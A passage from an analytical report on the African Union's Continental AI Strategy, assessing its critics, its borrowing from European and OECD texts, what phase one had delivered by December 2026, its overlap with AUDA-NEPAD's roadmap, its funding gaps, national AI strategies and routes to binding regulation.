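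The index uses data collected between November 2021 and November 2023, before the strategy existed. The figure therefore shows how little the Commission had to build on, but it cannot show whether the strategy worked. To fill the gap, Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, which is far more ambitious than the Commission's centre of excellence. The institute would test locally developed models and obtain enough computing power to evaluate the most advanced foreign ones. Segun and colleagues also want an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, tested for accuracy in more than 25 African languages.

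*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) compares the AU with individual governments. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten states and the AU, and the AI strategies or policy frameworks of the AU and thirteen countries (twelve by the count in their introduction). They rated each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and the detail of its institutional plans. All scored high on development. The AU's strategy scored medium-high on safety, level with four countries and behind only Nigeria and Morocco, while six countries scored low.

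Iluobe and Selvan's main complaint is that governments concentrate on "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, bias and cybercrime. They conclude that governments seem to give no attention to "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the erosion of democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. The Commission uses "structural" differently, for risks such as job losses.

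That conclusion goes too far in the AU's case. The Commission warns of foreign influence and election manipulation, notes that a handful of companies hold most of the data on Africans, and at least mentions existential risk. The complaint is fairer about remedies. The Commission offers little beyond research and diplomacy for these problems, though it also proposes media literacy and rules for digital platforms to counter election manipulation. The ratings are rough because they depend on the judgement of two readers, who don't report checking whether their independent scores would agree.

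### Are present harms more pressing?

Many Africans would say that the continent has more urgent problems than advanced AI. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said in 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity. A milder version of the argument is that a government short of doctors and teachers can reasonably spend its money on them before it worries about uncertain risks from AI systems that foreign companies build. The strategy supports part of this argument. By the Commission's figures, only 40% of Africans used the internet in 2023, and the continent had 1.8% of the world's large data centres.

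Iluobe and Selvan answer that AI is already causing harm in Africa through disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses. Segun and colleagues report that altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and that OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's presidential election. These harms are a good reason not to put off all work on safety, but a weaker reason for African governments to spend scarce money on the risks of future systems, because they all come from existing ones.

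For those risks, Iluobe and Selvan have a better argument about timing. A few rich countries are writing the rules for advanced AI now, and African governments will find it harder to change them later. Kenya is the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes. Sending experts to international meetings on AI costs little compared with building a power grid, so governments can do it without giving up much else. Segun and colleagues warn that if the countries leading these talks attend only to technical dangers, they may neglect the social and economic harms to which Africa is more exposed.

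### How much did the Commission borrow?

Yilma and Wodajo charge that the strategy leaves governments to copy European rules, and there is more evidence for this than the EU, Canadian and British laws they mention. The Commission added those laws to the text only after May, but the British list of safety threats was in the draft from the start. The definition of AI also looks borrowed. The Commission describes AI as serving "a set of objectives identified by humans", which is close to the OECD's 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped that phrase in November 2023. This matters for risk because a definition in which people always set the goals does not obviously cover a system that pursues a goal nobody intended.

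The strategy's other foreign ideas are international rather than specifically European. The Commission bases much of its approach on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which UNESCO's member states, including African ones, adopted unanimously. It also draws partly on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights for its human rights principle, and wants rules for cross-border data transfers to follow the AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data.

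The risks to African values are the strongest evidence against the charge. The British list does not include the loss of indigenous knowledge or the weakening of Pan-Africanism, and the Commission puts them in a separate category. These risks influence the remedies less. The Commission names Ubuntu, a philosophy that values the community above the individual, among its ethical principles, but bases no assessment or institution on it.

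The charge of copying Europe therefore fits the strategy's remedies better than its account of the risks, and the AU Commission borrowed even the remedies selectively. It recommends risk-based regulation without the risk levels, duties and fines that make the EU's version enforceable. Copying more of the European detail would have helped in some areas but not others. The AU could adopt a threshold for computing power unchanged, but it would need its own tests to find out whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice in Oromo. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ.

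## How the strategy is to be carried out, and what had been done by the end of 2026

The AU Commission leaves most of the work to governments. The strategy's chapter on implementation gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domestication, which they are to fulfil by writing and carrying out national AI strategies. The Commission coordinates, speaks for Africa abroad and raises money. The AU's "implementing agencies" and the regional economic communities provide training and technical help. AUDA-NEPAD is one of those agencies, although the chapter does not name it.

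The Commission acknowledges that the AU itself is short of expertise. It wants AU staff trained in AI so that they can run the research, events and monitoring in the strategy. It also says support must suit each country, since data laws and access to electricity and broadband vary so much, but it leaves the details to a separate implementation plan.

By April 2025, the AU was assisting governments through AUDA-NEPAD and other institutions, according to Mahamoud Ali Youssouf, the Commission's chairperson, in an AU statement carried by Future Media News (2025). The statement reports that 22 of 35 interested countries were receiving technical support. That figure appears under the AU's data policy framework, a separate document, so it probably does not count countries that had help with an AI strategy. AUDA-NEPAD also runs a project to support member states on responsible AI, with funding from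 Canada's International Development Research Centre, according to AI4D's *Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in African Union Member States*. Barbara Glover, who worked on the roadmap as a member of APET's secretariat, leads the project.

### The timetable and the missing budget

Phase one of the strategy covers 2025 and 2026 and is effectively a period of preparation. The Commission wants to start every activity in those two years, and in particular to have governance frameworks and national strategies written, money raised and officials trained. It also plans to create an advisory board and designate centres of excellence by the end of 2026. The only item it schedules for 2027 is a mid-term review. Phase two, which includes the "core projects", begins in 2028 and allows three years for delivery.

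The strategy sets no specific dates for the AI Ethics Board or the annual safety conference, only a general instruction to begin everything in phase one.

The Commission plans to track progress through an online portal, a dashboard and an African AI readiness index. Governments would supply much of the information by evaluating their own national strategies and reporting budgets and targets, though a government that set no targets would have little to measure its progress against. The rest would come from "regional AI observatories". The plan for an AU observatory was dropped before July 2024, so the Commission would have to rely on outside groups such as the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which the strategy names elsewhere.

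The strategy's section on resources is one paragraph long and doesn't say how much money is needed or available. In other sections, the Commission promises a financing strategy, a regional fund for responsible AI and two forums on finance between 2025 and 2030. It wants African governments and companies to provide most of the investment so that the continent controls its own AI, but describes the African private sector's contribution so far as "insignificant". The Executive Council had endorsed the strategy on condition that it cost the Union nothing, so the Commission had to look for other funding from the start. AlgeriaTech, a news site, lists UNESCO, the World Bank and the African Development Bank among the partners the Commission could turn to in phase one.

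### Two plans for much of the same work

AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap and the strategy overlap more than the agency suggests. It describes the roadmap as complementing the strategy by turning policy into practical steps.

| | Continental AI Strategy | AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | AU Commission | AUDA-NEPAD |
| First phase | 2025–2026 | 2025–2027 |
| Second phase | From 2028, after a review in 2027 | 2028–2030 |
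| Advisory bodies | Advisory Board on AI; AI Ethics Board | AI Governance Advisory Council |
| Funds | Regional fund for responsible AI, no amount given | Grant fund of $100 million and investment fund of $200 million, each over five years |
| Readiness index | African AI readiness index | AU AI Readiness Index |
| Dashboard | Set up by the AU | Built and managed by AUDA-NEPAD, with the Commission and others |
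| Regular reporting | Governments evaluate themselves | Annual continental report |

The division of labour is clearest where one body's plans go further than the other's. The Commission plans a mechanism to coordinate Africa's part in global negotiations and an expert group on peace and security. AUDA-NEPAD also wants African voices in those negotiations, but lists this among its aims for the years after 2030. It goes into more detail on money for start-ups and on pilots, which it plans in farming, schools and clinics by 2027. The roadmap's annex restores the amounts for the white paper's two funds and adds an annual competition with prizes of $100,000 to $2 million.

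AUDA-NEPAD and the African Union Commission claim some of the same responsibilities. AUDA-NEPAD calls itself the "lead agency" for AI implementation and describes the Commission and the regional economic communities as "facilitators of policy harmonisation". The strategy does not give the agency that status. Two readiness indexes would also burden small ministries, which might have to answer similar questions twice and could receive two different scores.

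A shared dashboard would be easy to arrange, since AUDA-NEPAD already proposes to work with the Commission on its own dashboard. It is less clear who would receive the data, because AUDA-NEPAD wants governments to report to an "AU AI Secretariat", which the strategy's chapter on implementation does not include. The schedules also do not match. AUDA-NEPAD will still be in its first phase when the Commission carries out its review in 2027, so the reviewers will have to judge a good deal of unfinished work.

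Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, warn of "policy fragmentation" across the AU, where several bodies have their own AI initiatives. They write for Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the AU's work on peace and security. They propose a single framework for all AU institutions, based on the AU's existing human rights, data protection and cybersecurity texts. This would help with principles, but the Commission and AUDA-NEPAD would still have to agree on who runs the index.

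### What phase one had produced

With less than a month of phase one left, one of the promised bodies was clearly at work.

| Promised item | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | The AU has referred to one; no public copy |
| Advisory Board on AI | No public trace |
| AI Ethics Board | Unconfirmed |
| Expert group on peace and security | Exists |
| Annual conference on safety and security | Unconfirmed; the AU held a general AI meeting in May 2025 |
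| Centres of excellence | One general centre under consideration in April 2026 |
| Readiness index | Unconfirmed |
| AI fund | Requested again in April 2026 |

The best evidence of what had been done is the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), from a ministerial meeting on AI on 16 April. The council, the AU organ responsible for preventing and managing conflicts, welcomed the work of the AI Advisory Group on Governance, Peace and Security, which matches the expert group in the strategy. The group's chairperson, Samson Itodo, briefed the ministers.

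The group had made progress on a policy brief, but the Commission had not finished two larger texts: a comprehensive study and a common African position on what AI means for peace, security, democracy and development. The ministers told the Commission to finish them quickly. They also asked the Commission and the group for periodic reports on new risks, with recommendations on regulation. This gives the group continuing work and a body to report to, which the strategy did not provide.

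The ministers were cautious about centres of excellence. The Commission had planned separate centres for agriculture, health, education and AI safety. The ministers directed it to "explore the establishment" of one African centre for research, policy coordination and training, "following due process". They also encouraged a network of existing national AI centres. The network looks more realistic than the new centre because the national centres already have staff and buildings.

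In a statement reproduced in the EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation*, the AU says it supports member states "through its five-year Implementation Plan". Either officials have not published this plan, or the statement refers loosely to the strategy's own timetable. The Commission was supposed to use the plan to take account of the differences between countries. Without a public plan, a ministry in a country with little electricity has the same list of tasks as one in Egypt.

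The Peace and Security Council's communiqué does not mention the Ethics Board, the safety conference or the readiness index. The omission is weak evidence about the board and the index, which lie outside the council's field, but somewhat stronger evidence about a conference on security, since the ministers listed other AI events. One was a policy dialogue that Ethiopia's government and the Commission held in Addis Ababa in May 2025. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Prosperity and Collaboration*, a report from PIDA, the AU's infrastructure programme, states that the dialogue drew people from more than 40 African countries. The dialogue was about development in general, so it is not the promised safety conference, though it may well be the 2025 conference that the Executive Council had asked for in Accra.

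AI has also gained some political standing. In February 2026 the Assembly named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as AU Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health, and it made new technologies part of the AU's theme for 2027. Neither decision sets up any of the missing bodies, but they could help because the theme year coincides with the mid-term review.

### Money and the Kigali declaration

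AUDA-NEPAD wants to place its AI Investment Fund inside a larger one, the Africa Education, Science, Technology and Innovation Fund, which the AU launched with the African Development Bank in early 2026 (Capital Ethiopia, 2026). But that April the Peace and Security Council was still asking the Commission to "expedite the establishment" of an African Fund for AI to pay for infrastructure and start-ups, which suggests that no such fund was operating. The Council did not say whether it meant AUDA-NEPAD's fund, the strategy's regional fund or a third one.

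In April 2025, at a summit in Kigali, most African governments endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which proposes a third fund, of $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources. That is 200 times the combined size of the two funds in AUDA-NEPAD's annex, and the declaration doesn't oblige anyone to contribute. The gap between the figures suggests that African institutions are far from agreeing on an estimate of what AI will cost.

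The declaration also proposes a scientific panel of African experts, from the continent and the diaspora, to study the risks and benefits of AI and advise governments. The Commission had already given much of this work to its own Advisory Board. A panel of scientists could be more independent of governments than an AU board, and it would give African negotiators research of their own to cite. But it would need a secretariat and a budget to produce anything regularly, and the AU has so far struggled to find either for the bodies in its strategy.

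A separate African AI Council has got further than the AU's Advisory Board, which has yet to appear. Smart Africa, the alliance of governments behind the 2021 *Blueprint*, announced the council at the Kigali summit. Radio Algérie's *Zerrouki Participates in Geneva in the Second Meeting* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the council adopted a two-year action plan and set up six committees to implement "the pillars of the African Strategy for Artificial Intelligence". If this phrase refers to the AU's strategy, a body outside the AU's structure has taken on part of the work of implementing it. The Peace and Security Council met a year after the Kigali summit and mentioned neither the declaration nor the AI council.

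Companies are another source of help. On 17 February 2026 the Commission signed a memorandum of understanding with Google on AI and digital skills, which the two parties tied to the Continental AI Strategy, according to CIO Africa's *AUC Signs Partnership With Google To Advance Africa's AI & Digital Capacity*. Two months later, the Peace and Security Council called for African control over "the entire AI ecosystem" and for industrial policies that support keeping data in Africa and disclosing source code. A company like Google is unlikely to welcome source code disclosure, so the Commission may find it harder to have both the partnership and the policy than to have one of them.

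### National strategies

In July 2024 the Commission counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe bring the total to at least nine. It is probably higher, since Iluobe and Selvan analysed strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries. Even thirteen would be less than a quarter of the AU's members, although countries were meant to write their strategies during phase one.

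More national AI strategies are being prepared. At the end of November, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* that officials and development partners had reviewed Gabon's draft.

It is unclear how much the AU's strategy contributed to these national plans. *Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda publish national AI plans* (Williams, 2026) presents the three countries' plans as examples of states turning the AU's guidance into action. But Rwanda published its policy in 2023, before the AU had a strategy. Kenya and Nigeria published theirs afterwards, but they might well have done so without the strategy, since the Commission had already listed both in July 2024 among countries taking significant steps towards an AI policy. Countries that had hardly begun by then would be a better test. Gabon and Zimbabwe are more promising evidence of the AU's influence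 because neither is on the Commission's list.

### From strategy to law

Kenya is carrying out its AI policy without a new law. It has a strategy for 2025–2030 and an implementation roadmap, with plans for data centres, computing platforms and datasets to train local models. Williams reports a target of more than 100,000 kilometres of optical fibre by 2027. Citizens can check whether the government has met targets like this and so hold a ministry to account to some extent, but the targets don't help a person whom an AI system has wrongly refused a loan.

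Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Charter in November 2026 to guide how the country carries out its plans for 2026–2030 (Whitehead, *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, 2026). The charter sets out ethical principles. Cabinet approval gives it weight inside government, but a company would normally face penalties only under a law or regulation.

South Africa, which hosts AUDA-NEPAD, has moved more slowly. The government published a draft national AI policy in April 2026. Whitehead's *South Africa's Draft national AI policy* (2026) described this as a turning point for organisations that develop or use AI. By August the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, had appointed an independent panel to review the policy "as it is drafted". That phrase, from AfricaBusiness.com's *Bowmans Joins South African AI Association Advisory Board to Support Responsible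 AI* (2026), suggests officials were still writing or rewriting the text. On 5 December, Williams still placed the country at "framework stage". A law would come after the final policy, so it is probably years away.

### Can the strategy lead to binding rules?

Yilma and Wodajo's complaint that the AU Commission never laid out a path to legislation looks stronger after two years in which the AU itself has produced mainly meetings, requests and an advisory group on AI. Defenders of the strategy can reply that Europe started the same way. The European Commission published an AI strategy in April 2018, a white paper in February 2020 and a proposed law in April 2021, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The EU also had no bill nearly two and a half years after its strategy, so on timing alone the AU is not late.

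The AU compares less favourably with the EU on institutions. The European Commission can propose a law that, once the EU's parliament and governments pass it, applies directly in every member state and can be enforced in court. The AU's Assembly and Executive Council could also bind members, but neither has done so on AI. The usual alternative is a treaty, which can take years to enter into force. AU leaders adopted the convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but not enough states had ratified it for it to take effect until 2023. If an AI treaty took that long, companies would have replaced the systems it was written to regulate long before it took effect.

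The Commission promises to develop model AI regulations and legislation that member states can adapt, in a list of actions that the strategy's critics tend to overlook. A model law binds nobody until a parliament passes it, but it would save a small justice ministry months of drafting and make rules more alike across the continent. It would also address the worry that governments will copy Europe's law because they have no other model. Producing these model laws is among the cheapest of the tasks left over from phase one.

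Regional blocs may also move faster than the AU as a whole. East African Community ministers were considering a draft regional AI strategy in November 2026, according to Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026). The Community's legislative assembly can pass acts that bind its members, so binding legislation could follow its strategy, an option the AU's strategy lacks.

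At continental level, the Peace and Security Council came closest to calling for firmer rules. In April 2026 it advocated the gradual development of AI "regulatory frameworks/charter" in line with international humanitarian law and meaningful human control. In AU usage a charter is often a treaty, as with the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The Council did not choose between frameworks and a charter, and it set no date.
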